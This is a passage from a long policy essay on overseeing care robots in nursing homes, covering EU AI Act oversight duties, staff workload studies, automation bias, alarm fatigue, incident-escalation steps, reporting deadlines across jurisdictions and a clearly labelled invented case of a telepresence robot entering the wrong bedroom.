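The EU could restore the duty without bringing back double assessment. Article 2(2) of the AI Act lists the provisions that still apply to Section B products, and lawmakers could add Article 26 to that list, at least for machinery. The supplier would go through a single assessment, and the care home would again have to assign someone with the training, authority and support to oversee the robot. This change would not cover robots whose AI is not high-risk, such as a heavy delivery robot with a conventional scanner. A member state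 would have to cover those by putting the duty in its care law, where it could apply to any robot that moves among residents.

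## Can staff on a shift supervise a robot?

A legal duty to appoint an overseer achieves little if that person cannot do the job. In the Singapore and Chengdu interviews, staff mostly described what they expected of robots they had never used. Other researchers have followed staff whose workplaces already had a robot or a monitoring system, and found that the staff spent much of their effort keeping it working.

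### The work behind an autonomous robot

*Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech, 2026) describes a temi robot's first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona in spring 2023. The developers had programmed it to announce meals, give the news and weather, hold conversations and join the weekly music session in the dining hall. Thirty residents took part, all women from the sections for healthier people. Six care workers took turns dealing with the robot, and a nurse had the job of monitoring it. Ramirez-Nethersole spent about two days a week there, observing and often helping.

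Two engineers took nearly a whole afternoon to map the room and came back only twice. A caregiver did most of the remaining work. She programmed the robot's side of conversations remotely and in real time, dealt with frequent glitches, encouraged residents to talk to it and rephrased their questions. When she was busy with other duties, the robot did nothing for long periods.

One morning the employee who knew the robot switched it on and went to work in another part of the building, curious to see how it would manage. A few minutes later a colleague called her on the walkie-talkie and asked her to turn it off "because it had gone mad". It was following someone around the room and not responding to commands. The colleague had noticed the fault at once but did not stop the robot herself. Perhaps she did not know how, or did not think it was her place, but either way the home had only one person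 overseeing a robot that six people worked beside.

The music session went no better. The organiser normally held residents' hands and moved them to the rhythm, but she had to stay beside the robot to operate it. The home took the robot out of the session, and over the seven weeks it came to spend most of its time switched off at the back of the room.

This was one robot in its first weeks, running scripted dialogue that left most residents' questions unanswered. A current language model would improve the conversation but would not have stopped the robot from following someone around the room. The home's staff also had a researcher to share the work, which most homes will not have.

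Earlier interviews in British Columbia covered a simpler robot, the Double, which is a screen on wheels that relatives drive from their own homes. For *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024) spoke to 22 staff in four care homes and a hospital. Staff liked being able to leave the robot in a room, where relatives could call in without staff help. But they still had to clean it and keep it charged and online. In the hospital, they also wheeled it to the patient's room ten minutes before each call and took it back afterwards.

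The staff had 20 to 30 minutes of training. The obstacles they named included poor Wi-Fi, a lack of technical support and too few staff. Ren and colleagues also encountered the staffing problem, and held one-to-one interviews where a site could not release more than two people at once and still care for its residents. The researchers had picked staff who were central to introducing the robot, so other staff may have found it harder to use.

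### Workarounds that become rules

Monitoring systems create a different kind of work, because staff have to respond to them at all hours. In *Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes*, Chang and Wang (2026) followed the introduction of one such system in two homes for six months and interviewed 30 caregivers. The system used motion sensors, pressure mats, wearable trackers and microphones to detect falls. A robot that monitors residents for falls would raise similar alerts, although this system was not a robot.

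False alarms were frequent at first. One young caregiver and her colleague split the extra work, with one checking rooms in person and the other keeping handwritten logs. They were still doing both after the system had run well for two weeks. "But we couldn't just trust it," she said, because a real fall might not set off an alarm. Another caregiver spent two nights adjusting the mats for a resident with Parkinson's disease, whose tremors kept setting them off. She expected to have to readjust them if the resident's medication changed.

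Some adjustments reduced monitoring. One caregiver turned off a voice-activated alert because it made a resident uneasy, and worried that someone would notice and ask. The caregiver may well have been right about the resident, but staff rarely recorded such decisions formally, so a colleague on the next shift could have assumed that the alert was still on.

Over the six months, the staff turned many of these private judgments into shared rules. They kept a spreadsheet of faults and attempted fixes. Day staff had prioritized preventing falls, while night staff had prioritized sleep, and after weeks of argument they agreed on separate settings for each shift. A laminated flowchart followed, which one caregiver called "our peace treaty between shifts". In the rehabilitation area, where the sensors registered stretching exercises as falls, the team muted non-urgent alerts during therapy and checked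 the cameras before escalating.

Junior staff more often made up for the system's faults with extra checks and logging, while experienced colleagues were better placed to get a procedure changed for the whole shift. Both homes were also unusually strong. They were national demonstration sites, managers said that their caregivers needed a college degree and two years' experience, and an engineering team was still improving the system in response to their complaints. A home that buys a finished product and has high staff turnover can expect less help and slower learning.

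### More staff in homes with robots

The best evidence that robots reduce staff workload comes from Japan. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 national survey of nursing homes. Simply comparing homes that buy robots with those that don't would be misleading, because they may differ in many other ways, so the study relied on the fact that some prefectures planned to subsidise more robots than others. If those plans were unrelated to how well local homes were staffed, any difference in staffing that followed the subsidies should be due to the robots.

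Homes that adopted robots had less trouble keeping staff. They also employed 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses, according to the Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* (2026). All of the growth was in flexible, often part-time contracts.

Effects of that size are surprising, given that the subsidy typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about 1,000 dollars. Later surveys suggest smaller effects in the same direction. For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with 3 percent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people in a typical home. Homes with more robots also used fewer restraints and had fewer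 bed sores, but robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls.

These results suggest that robots do not simply add to carers' work, since people rarely stay longer in a job that has become harder. But the surveys did not measure the time staff spent resetting robots or answering their alerts, and a home might hire part-timers partly because the robots need attention. Eggleston and colleagues themselves cite a review that found few studies in which technology consistently reduced support staff's workload. The Barcelona and Chinese studies also cover the first weeks and months of use, when faults are most common, whereas many of the Japanese homes were already used to their devices.

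Oversight also depends on how experienced the staff are. According to Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, Lee says that robot use in Japan was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced workers and less demand for experienced ones. In the Chinese homes, experienced caregivers developed a new procedure in response to a recurring fault. If the Japanese pattern holds elsewhere, homes with robots could have more people on the rota but fewer who can tell when something is wrong with the robot.

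### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the deference to machines that Green describes, can lead a carer to act on a wrong output or miss a problem the machine did not flag.

The experiment closest to a night shift is in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about each of ten past patients from 0 to 10. For each case they had either no help, an AI prediction of whether the patient was about to need emergency care, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Performance was scored on a measure that rewarded high concern for emergencies and low concern for everyone else. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate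 predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, but that performance fell by more than 100 percent when the prediction was most wrong. The highlighted data did little to help, even when it contradicted the prediction.

Wrong AI advice also misled qualified staff in a study of wound photographs. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, had 223 physicians and nurses judge whether moisture had damaged the skin. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance of being right to about 91 percent. Incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy correspondingly. Longer experience improved accuracy, but how much people said they trusted AI made no significant difference.

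Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice from an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from such a system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

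In other experiments, people followed wrong advice much less often. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public did so in 9 percent of trials and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

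The figures differ partly because the 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, while the mammogram figures cover only cases in which it was wrong. A fall detector that is usually right could therefore mislead a carer only a few times a month, yet do so on most of the nights when it fails.

None of this research measures how often staff check a room when the system is silent, which is what a care home most needs to know. *What is Human in Judgment?* measured automation bias only by counting wrong advice that people followed, not problems they missed because the system raised no flag. The nursing evidence in general is so thin that Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, had to use data from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates to set part of a model of nurses' reliance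 on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one experiment that bears on this problem, in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Checking a room when the sensor is silent also takes extra effort, because staff have to walk down the corridor and perhaps wake someone.

### Alarms that staff stop answering

After enough alarms that turn out to need no action, staff develop alarm fatigue and answer later alarms more slowly, silence them or ignore them.

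Most of the evidence comes from intensive care, where alarms are far more frequent than in a care home. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which 93 percent of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The survey *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) found an average fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses who reported that fewer than 30 percent of their alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who reported that more than 70 percent needed none. Both findings rely on self-reports, and tired nurses may simply remember more false alarms.

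The same carer can have both problems on one night. She doubts the robot's alerts because they are usually wrong, but still relies on it when there is no alert, because it was supposed to save her from checking every room.

### One night, 480 checks

A made-up example shows how this happens even with a fairly accurate robot. A home has 60 residents and two carers on an eight-hour night shift. The robot checks every resident once an hour, which makes 480 checks. In one check, the resident has fallen. The robot detects 90 percent of falls and wrongly reports a fall in 2 percent of the other checks.

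The carers can expect about 9.6 false alerts (2 percent of 479) and 0.9 real ones. That makes about 10.5 alerts, roughly one every 46 minutes, of which about one in twelve is real. If each takes three minutes to answer, answering them all takes about half an hour.

Making the same 480 checks in person, at a minute each, would take eight hours instead of half an hour. Eight hours is half of the two carers' combined time. The time saved may be one reason why monitoring robots stand out in the Japanese results.

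Eleven of every twelve trips are for false alarms, and some alerts will come while both carers are turning a resident in bed. If the carers start skipping one alert in four, the robot will still detect 90 percent of falls, but the chance that a carer responds to a fall will drop to about 68 percent.

Halving the false-alarm rate to 1 percent brings the total down to 5.7 alerts, and about one in six is then real. The carers save only 14 minutes, but each alert is twice as likely to be worth answering. Falls are also rarer than one a night in most homes of this size, and this changes the odds far more than the time:

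| Checks wrongly flagged | Falls | Alerts a night | Share that are real | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | One a night | 10.5 | 1 in 12 | 31 minutes |
| 1 percent | One a night | 5.7 | 1 in 6 | 17 minutes |
| 2 percent | One a week | 9.7 | 1 in 76 | 29 minutes |
| 1 percent | One a week | 4.9 | 1 in 38 | 15 minutes |

With one fall a week and the original robot, a carer could answer every alert for a week without finding anyone on the floor.

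The supplier can usually reduce false alarms by making the robot less sensitive, but it may then miss more falls. If it detected 80 percent of falls instead of 90 percent, it would miss twice as many. Carers would notice that the night was quieter, but they would have no way of knowing about the additional missed falls.

The robot checks the room again an hour later and might detect the fall then. It will probably miss it again if the cause is still there, for example if the resident is lying behind the bed. A fifth of the Japanese providers with monitoring devices have stopped regular rounds for residents who need checking at night, and in such a home nobody may find her until morning. The young caregiver who kept checking rooms in person was guarding against this.

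### What a carer can watch, and who watches the rest

A carer can oversee a robot if its faults are visible and develop slowly, and if it requires her attention rarely enough to fit around her other work. A delivery robot stuck against a hoist meets these conditions. The temi robot in Barcelona did too, since anyone in the dining hall could see that it was following someone. A carer can also oversee guided walks if she is nearby and the robot moves at the resident's pace.

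A carer on shift can answer a fall detector's alerts, but she cannot oversee the detector when it misses a fall, because nothing alerts her. She also cannot see what a robot stores or where it sends its data. She misses rare faults because she has probably never seen them before and has nothing to compare them with.

Staff in the corridor find it just as hard to tell when someone is using a robot remotely. In the four care homes in British Columbia, the Double stayed in residents' rooms, some of which were shared, for between two and twelve months, and relatives could connect at any hour. Residents could end a call by pressing an icon on the screen, but relatives ended every call. At night, one of these homes had one staff member for every 25 residents. A staff member there could not have known who was looking into which room, or whether a roommate was getting undressed.

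The case for oversight by care staff therefore applies to what the robot does in the corridor, but not to stored images or remote connections. It depends on everyone on the shift being able to stop the robot, not only the colleague who knows it best. Each shift also needs some experienced staff with the authority to turn a workaround into a rule.

Those faults need safeguards in the robot and someone at the supplier who reads its records. The supplier can restrict who connects to the robot and when, and it can compare false alarms across many homes. It can't find missed falls this way, because a night with a missed fall looks like a quiet night in the robot's log. Only the carer who finds the resident knows that the robot failed, so even the best technical monitoring depends on the carer reporting it.

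The care provider decides how much of the time saved goes back into checking. In the example, one round of all 60 rooms at 2 a.m. would take an hour and find anyone the robot had missed up to then. The two carers would still save more than six hours compared with making every check themselves. The provider can also test the staff and the robot together before relying on them. Morey and colleagues recommend including cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, because a trial in which the robot is always right cannot show what happens when it is wrong.

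Where the law requires a competent overseer, as Article 26 does, a home can comply too easily if public inspectors accept a name and a training certificate as proof. They would learn more by asking how many alerts the night shift received last week, how many were real and who was free to answer them.

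## Does a failure reach someone who can act on it?

When a robot fails to detect a fall, the supplier can't look for the fault and the manager can't bring back the night rounds until the carer who finds the resident reports it. Care homes already escalate falls and medication errors, but a robot makes the escalation route longer because the people who can change its software work for another company, and a single event may concern several authorities.

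### The ladder, step by step

A care home can write down its escalation route as a series of steps, each with a trigger, a responsible person, an action and a time limit. The law sets the time limits for notifying authorities. The other time limits below are suggestions that a home would have to test against its own staffing.

| Step | Trigger | Who | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot touches someone, is in the wrong place or looks wrong | Any carer nearby | Stops the robot, attends to the resident, calls the shift lead | At once; call within 5 minutes |
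| Contain | The carer's call | Shift lead | Takes the robot out of use, saves the logs, checks on other residents | 30 minutes |
| Classify | The shift lead's report | Manager and data protection officer | Decide whether the event involves injury, personal data or both, and whom the law requires them to tell | 4 hours, including nights and weekends |
| Diagnose | The home's report | Supplier | Finds the cause and works out which other homes it affects | Reply within 1 hour, first findings within 24 |
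| Tell authorities | The classification or the diagnosis | Manager or supplier, depending on the law | Sends a first report, then adds to it | Set by law |
| Tell the resident and family | Any injury, or any image or data that reached the wrong person | Manager, with a carer the resident knows | Explains what happened and what the home is doing | Same day |

Every escalation step needs a fallback, or the report will stop at the first person who is busy, for example with bathing someone. If the shift lead doesn't answer within ten minutes, the carer should ring the manager on call.

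The carer decides only whether the robot should stop. She doesn't have to work out whether she has seen a software fault or a data breach, so she can help a frightened resident.

The shift lead has to make the robot safe without destroying evidence, and these aims can conflict. Some machines lose recent data when they lose power, and others overwrite their logs within days. The supplier should explain in advance how to isolate its robot safely, and should save its own copy of the logs as soon as the home asks. A corrective update can also destroy evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the AI Act requires a supplier investigating a serious incident involving a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

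A data protection officer advises an organisation on data protection law and deals with the authority that enforces it. A small care home may share an officer with other homes or hire one from outside, but the officer still needs to be reachable by phone at weekends.

The table lists telling the resident last, but she should be told before the other steps are finished. She can be told that a stranger has seen her undressed before the supplier has diagnosed the fault.

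### Reporting deadlines

The table gives the legal deadlines as they stand in December 2026.

| Event | Who tells whom | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach (GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | Care provider tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Yes |
| Personal data breach with a high risk to people (GDPR) | Care provider tells the people affected | Without undue delay | Yes |
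| Serious incident with high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 73) | Supplier tells the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not in practice before 2 December 2027 |
| Serious incident with a medical device (EU Medical Device Regulation) | Manufacturer tells the national device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
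| Actively exploited vulnerability (EU Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer tells the national computer security team | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Severe security incident (EU Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer tells the national computer security team | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report within a month | Since 11 September 2026 |
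| Death or serious injury involving a medical device (US) | Nursing home tells the manufacturer, and for a death also the Food and Drug Administration | 10 working days | Yes |
| Alleged abuse or neglect, or an injury of unknown source (US) | Nursing home tells its administrator and the state | 2 hours if it involves abuse or serious bodily injury, otherwise 24 | Yes |
| Serious injury or alleged abuse (England) | Care provider tells the Care Quality Commission | Without delay | Yes |
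| Work-related accident that sends a resident straight to hospital (Great Britain) | Care provider tells the workplace safety regulator | Without delay, with a report within 10 days | Yes |
| Personal data breach (UK) | Care provider tells the data protection regulator | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Yes |
| Death, or an accident that needs a doctor (Japan) | Care provider tells the municipality | First report within about 5 days, under national guidance | Yes |

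The AI Act's deadline, set in Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*, but the duty has nothing to apply to yet because the high-risk rules it depends on haven't started. The Act also required the Commission to issue guidance on it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still taking comments on a draft that November, according to Latham & Watkins.

Even after the duty starts, reports about the same robot will sometimes go to different authorities. If a robot is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a therapeutic robot breaks a resident's arm, the report will therefore go to the device authority, but a report of unlawful discrimination by that robot will go to whichever authority the country has chosen to receive AI reports.

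The Cyber Resilience Act, the newest law in force here, covers products with software and network connections, including most care robots that aren't medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers report once, through a shared platform, and the receiving team normally passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale. Most of the Act's other requirements begin in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page, but the reporting duties also cover robots sold before then. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts many older systems.

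The 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. But negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

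The higher threshold matters more for care homes than the extra day. It would match the threshold for telling the people affected, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. At present, a home that wrongly decides not to tell a resident about a breach will often still have to report it to the authority, which can correct the mistake. Under the proposal, a single judgement by the home would determine both whether to tell the resident and whether to report the breach. If that judgement were wrong, nobody outside the home would hear of the breach. The EU's data protection bodies nevertheless supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. An authority that receives fewer trivial reports may have more time for serious ones.

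American nursing homes can face the shortest reporting deadlines, but only when someone alleges abuse or neglect, or when nobody knows what caused an injury. An accident that staff know the robot caused doesn't trigger these deadlines by itself. The deadlines apply regardless of whether the robot contains AI or who made it. The EU's product laws put the duty to report mostly on the supplier, which can report only what it has heard about.

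### The wrong bedroom: an invented case

In this invented case, a care home in an EU country has a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that relatives use to call residents. The robot isn't a medical device.

At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the supplier installs an update. The update restores an old list of room numbers and switches off the setting that keeps the robot's camera off until a resident accepts a call. At 7:40, a woman calls her father in room 21. The robot drives to room 12, where another resident is getting dressed, and streams video of her to the caller. The robot also knocks over her walking frame as she reaches for it. She sits down hard on the bed and bruises her wrist.

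A carer hears the frame fall and presses the stop button at 7:42. The wheels lock, but the call continues because the button controls only movement. She throws a towel over the camera, finds the icon that ends the call and turns to the resident. By 7:50 the shift lead has locked the robot in an office and left a message on the supplier's emergency line asking the company to save the logs. The safety problem and the privacy problem then go through different reporting routes.

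At 8:00 a nurse examines the resident, finds only the bruise and plans to check it again at noon. The manager arrives at 8:30 and classifies the event as a minor injury. Care law in the home's country requires a report to the inspectorate only if a resident needs hospital treatment, so she records the injury in the home's own system.

The supplier rings back at 9 a.m. and by 11:30 has found the old room list. Every robot with the update could enter the wrong bedroom, so at 1 p.m. the supplier suspends calls on all of them and tells the other homes why. EU product law also requires the supplier to inform the market surveillance authority if it has reason to believe its product presents a risk, but doesn't specify a number of days. The supplier informs the authority on Wednesday afternoon.

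The home can hardly claim that it learned of the privacy breach later than 7:42, when the carer saw a stranger's face on the screen, so the 72-hour reporting deadline is 7:42 on Friday. The manager calls the data protection officer at 8:35 and the caller at 8:45. The caller says she saw someone she didn't know and made no recording. The manager explains why her father never appeared.

At 9:15 the manager and a carer the resident trusts tell her that a stranger saw her for about two minutes. They explain what the caller said about recording and what will happen next. She asks them not to tell her son. He has no legal authority to act for her, so they don't. If she lacked the capacity to decide, her legal representative would need to know.

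At 2 p.m. the supplier sends the logs, which show that at 7:05 the robot had also streamed video of a man asleep in room 9 before he could accept a call from his brother. Nobody had noticed. The home tells him that afternoon. Without the logs, the home would have reported one breach instead of two, and the man would never have known about his.

The data protection officer considers the risk high because the first recipient was a stranger and the resident was undressed. The officer notifies the authority at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, about 26 hours after the carer pressed stop. Some details are still missing, but the GDPR allows a home to supply them later.

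The supplier has to decide whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies. Freshfields explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without permission. Nobody attacked this robot, but an incident can be severe without an attacker if it affects the product's ability to protect sensitive data. A faulty update that opens a bedroom camera arguably does that. The supplier received the shift lead's message at 7:50 on Tuesday, so it sends an early warning that evening to avoid missing the 24-hour limit. It submits the full notification on Thursday and has a month for the final report.

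In this case, an authority learns of the video breach faster and more reliably than it learns of the collision. The home must report the breach within a fixed time, but the authority learns of the bruise from the collision only because the supplier concludes that its own product is dangerous.

If the resident had broken her hip, an American nursing home would have had to tell the state within two hours only if someone had alleged abuse or neglect, because the home knew the cause of the injury. An English home would have had to notify the Care Quality Commission without delay, and also the workplace safety regulator if she went straight to hospital. For the home in this example, the duty would still have come from national care law, because no system is yet covered by the AI Act's reporting rules.

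The day of the week also matters. If the robot had entered the bedroom at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the breach report would have been due at 6 p.m. on Monday. If the home's manager and data protection officer had not spoken until Monday morning, they would have had one working day to find out what happened.

### What happens to reports in care homes

In the invented home, a carer spoke up, a manager answered and a supplier rang back. Research on ordinary incidents gives some idea of how often reports get that far. *Systematic review of types of safety incidents and the processes and systems* (Scott, Sykes and colleagues, 2024) covers 106 studies of incident reporting in care homes in 19 high-income countries. More than a third of the studies came from the United States.

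Forty of the studies described electronic reporting systems, and only four described purely handwritten forms. Where studies specified who filed the reports, nursing staff did so most often. Fifteen studies described homes or their owners using the reports to produce summaries or spot trends, but only seven mentioned using them to learn or to change care. Nine described sharing reports with staff inside the organisation, six with outside bodies and three with families or guardians. Five noted a lack of feedback.

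These are counts of studies, not homes, and researchers may not have asked about families in the studies that don't mention them. The studies were also only of fair quality on average. Still, they suggest that reports often reach a database but less often get an answer. Carers who hear nothing back have little reason to keep reporting a robot's mistakes.

The number of reports is also hard to interpret. In one British home in the review, staff reported 150 falls before the home installed assistive technology and none six months afterwards. In a second home, reported falls rose from 52 to 72. In six Canadian homes, error reports rose from 798 to 2,289 after an intervention. Any of these changes could reflect what happened to residents, how willing staff were to report it, or both. A home that counts reported robot incidents has the same problem unless it also checks the robot's log.

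### "Stop and Watch"

Care homes already have a checklist, "Stop and Watch", that helps carers recognise early signs that a resident is getting worse. Each letter of the name stands for a sign, such as seeming different from usual, talking less or eating less. A carer who ticks one tells a nurse, and doesn't need to know what is wrong.

Nguyen, Georgara and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting “Stop and Watch” in Elderly Care with Socially Assistive Robots*, describe how problems can go unreported. Carers may miss signs when they are short of time, and they interpret the same behaviour differently depending on their experience. They don't always record observations in a structured form at shift changes, so a concern may not be passed on when the carer goes home.

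The researchers held a workshop in a UK care home with 21 people: care staff and nurses, technologists, specialists in data governance, managers, and five robotics researchers. The participants saw a small robot called Buddy, which detected abnormal events and sent data to a dashboard. They liked the idea of using a system to detect slow changes, such as missed meals or falling fluid intake, and of checking on residents at night without waking them.

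They were less sure what would happen when the system failed. They asked who would deal with faults and feared that the work would fall to staff. When they were asked who should be responsible for a wrong decision, they first agreed on the general manager, then suggested that a person should supervise the system's decisions. The medical professionals leaned towards requiring human approval every time. The carers doubted that the technology would get help to residents sooner.

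One workshop can't show how often observations are lost, and none of the five groups consisted of residents or relatives. But the doubt about who fixes faults matters because the participants included the managers and technologists who would have to decide, and a night carer won't know whom to call if they don't.

The checklist could serve as a model for reporting robot faults. A card on the robot might list a few signs that anyone can recognise: the robot goes to the wrong room, passes too close, repeats itself, or has its camera light on when nobody is calling. Ticking one sign would be enough to start the escalation process. The card would also need a line in the handover notes, or it would have the same weakness as the checklist.

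### When outsiders find the flaw

People outside care homes sometimes find failures. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee found four flaws in the temi, the robot that the nursing home near Barcelona later tried. Together the flaws could have let a stranger join video calls and steer the robot. The researchers told the manufacturer on 5 March, and it had fixed the flaws by 15 July. They published their findings in August and praised the company as one of the most responsive they had worked with.

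Nineteen weeks is therefore a good result, at least by the researchers' standards. Keeping a flaw quiet until a fix is ready protects users from attackers who would otherwise learn of it. But homes using the robot during those weeks had no public warning and no reason to keep it out of bedrooms.

In August 2025 a researcher who publishes as BobDaHacker found flaws in the systems behind delivery robots made by Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose machines work in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. The flaws could have let outsiders redirect the robots. By the researcher's account, messages to the company's sales, support and technical staff went unanswered. The researcher then contacted two large Japanese restaurant groups that used the robots. Pudu replied within about two days and fixed the flaws.

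The company acted when its big customers asked, so a home that leases one robot may have little influence. Such a home would do better to report a fault jointly with other homes, or to have a named contact and a response time written into the contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act's new deadlines might not have helped in either case. They cover flaws that a malicious actor has exploited, whereas these researchers were reporting flaws so that the manufacturers could fix them. From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to publish a contact address for such reports and have a policy for handling them. An address would have given BobDaHacker somewhere to send a report, but no deadline for a reply.

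### Where reports get stuck

A report can fail because the form has no suitable category. The incident types that appeared most often in the studies Scott and colleagues reviewed were residents' behaviour, clinical procedures, documentation, medication and falls. A carer whose form has these headings will probably file a collision with a robot as a fall if the resident fell, and may not file a near miss at all. The bedroom video fits none of the headings. If six homes in a chain each record a robot collision as a fall, head office will see six falls but not the pattern of robot collisions. Adding a "robot involved" box that carers can tick for any type of incident would take very little work.

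Fear of blame stops reports even earlier. The Chengdu assistant whose employer fined her for breaking a rule she didn't know about would have had good reason not to report a robot she had failed to stop. The Chinese caregiver who muted a resident's alert worried that someone would ask about it. To address this fear, a home can accept reports without asking who was at fault and tell the people who made them what changed. It should still investigate deliberate harm, since a promise never to blame anyone would protect a carer who used the robot to spy on a resident.

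The supplier may not answer, as the researcher who wrote to Pudu found. An escalation process that depends on the supplier's diagnosis would then stall. The care home should therefore be able to complete every step before the diagnosis on its own, keep the robot out of use until the supplier responds, and tell the authorities what it knows without waiting to learn the cause.

Each authority can also assume that another is dealing with the matter. No documented case of this with a care robot has come to light, but the law does not rule it out. In the invented case, the data protection authority heard only about the camera, the computer security team only about the update and the market surveillance authority only about the collision. The care inspectorate, which knows the home best, heard about none of them.

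The EU has tried to reduce this risk for high-risk AI. A market surveillance authority that receives a report about a breach of fundamental rights must inform the public bodies that protect those rights. The Omnibus also requires the authority and these bodies to cooperate closely and assist each other. But these duties don't cover the robot in room 12, because any high-risk AI it has falls under machinery law.

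The Commission has proposed a single entry point where an organisation would report an incident once and the system would forward the report. According to CMS, it would cover the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and several other laws, but that list does not include AI Act or medical device reports. Even for the laws covered, reporting could remain complex in practice, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). White reports that the member states would prefer national entry points to a European one. That might suit a care home, which operates in one country, but a supplier with customers in ten countries would have to deal with more than one entry point.

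Until a better system exists, the manager has to keep her own record of each incident. One page is enough, listing each body that might need to know, who told it, when, and the reference number it gave in reply. If the only entry beside an authority's name is "the supplier is handling it", she should ask the supplier for the authority's reference number.

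## What does it take to put a failure right?

Remediation means putting a failure right for the robot, for the data and for the person harmed. After every authority has acknowledged the manager's report, the robot still has its fault, copies of the bedroom video may still exist, and the resident in room 12 still has a bruised wrist. These problems are rarely all resolved at the same time. A carer can stop the robot in seconds, but the repair may take weeks. Deleting every copy of a recording can take a month if the supplier keeps backups that long. A resident may fear the robot for longer still, so a home shouldn't close the incident on the day the robot goes back to work.

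### Finding the cause and choosing a fix

A failure has to be contained before its cause is known, because diagnosis is often slow. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes two small humanoid robots that gave directions at the front desk of a university building for about a month in 2019. After a few weeks, a rare fault appeared in the software that controlled their gestures, and the team needed several days of reading sensor logs to find and patch it. They lost only some data, but in a care home, residents would still have needed their meals, calls or night checks during those days.

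If a delivery robot scrapes a resident's ankle because its brakes are worn, the corrective action is to replace the brakes and change the inspection schedule. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that motors, brakes, sensors and batteries can wear out in ways that software cannot correct, so an update won't help.

The choice of fix depends on the cause and on who is able to make the change:

| Fix | Example | Who can make it | How the home tests it |
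|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | Robot waits at bedroom doors instead of going in | Home, if the supplier gives it access | Send the robot to each door and see where it stops |
| Retrain staff | Carers learn to end a call as well as stop the wheels | Home | Each carer does it unaided on her own shift |
| Update the software | Updates no longer overwrite the list of rooms | Supplier | Recreate the failure, then test related functions |
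| Replace a part | New brakes or a new sensor | Supplier's technician | Measure the stopping distance with a loaded tray |
| Withdraw the robot | Carers take a tablet to residents for calls | Home | Time the extra work for a week |

Retraining works when staff didn't know what to do, and it is tempting because it is cheap and the home can start the same day. But if the robot went to the wrong room because its list was wrong, telling carers to be more vigilant doesn't fix the fault, and it means they will be blamed the next time it happens.

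### Why a repair can cause the next fault

An update can break something that worked before. According to *Physical AI*, a change to how a robot perceives, schedules or controls its actions may invalidate the assumptions behind its safety tests. Suppose a supplier installs better vision software so that its robot recognises more walking frames, but the new software takes 0.3 seconds to respond instead of 0.1. At half a metre a second, with the braking assumed earlier, the robot now needs about 28 centimetres to stop instead of 18, so it hits some frames that it would previously have avoided.

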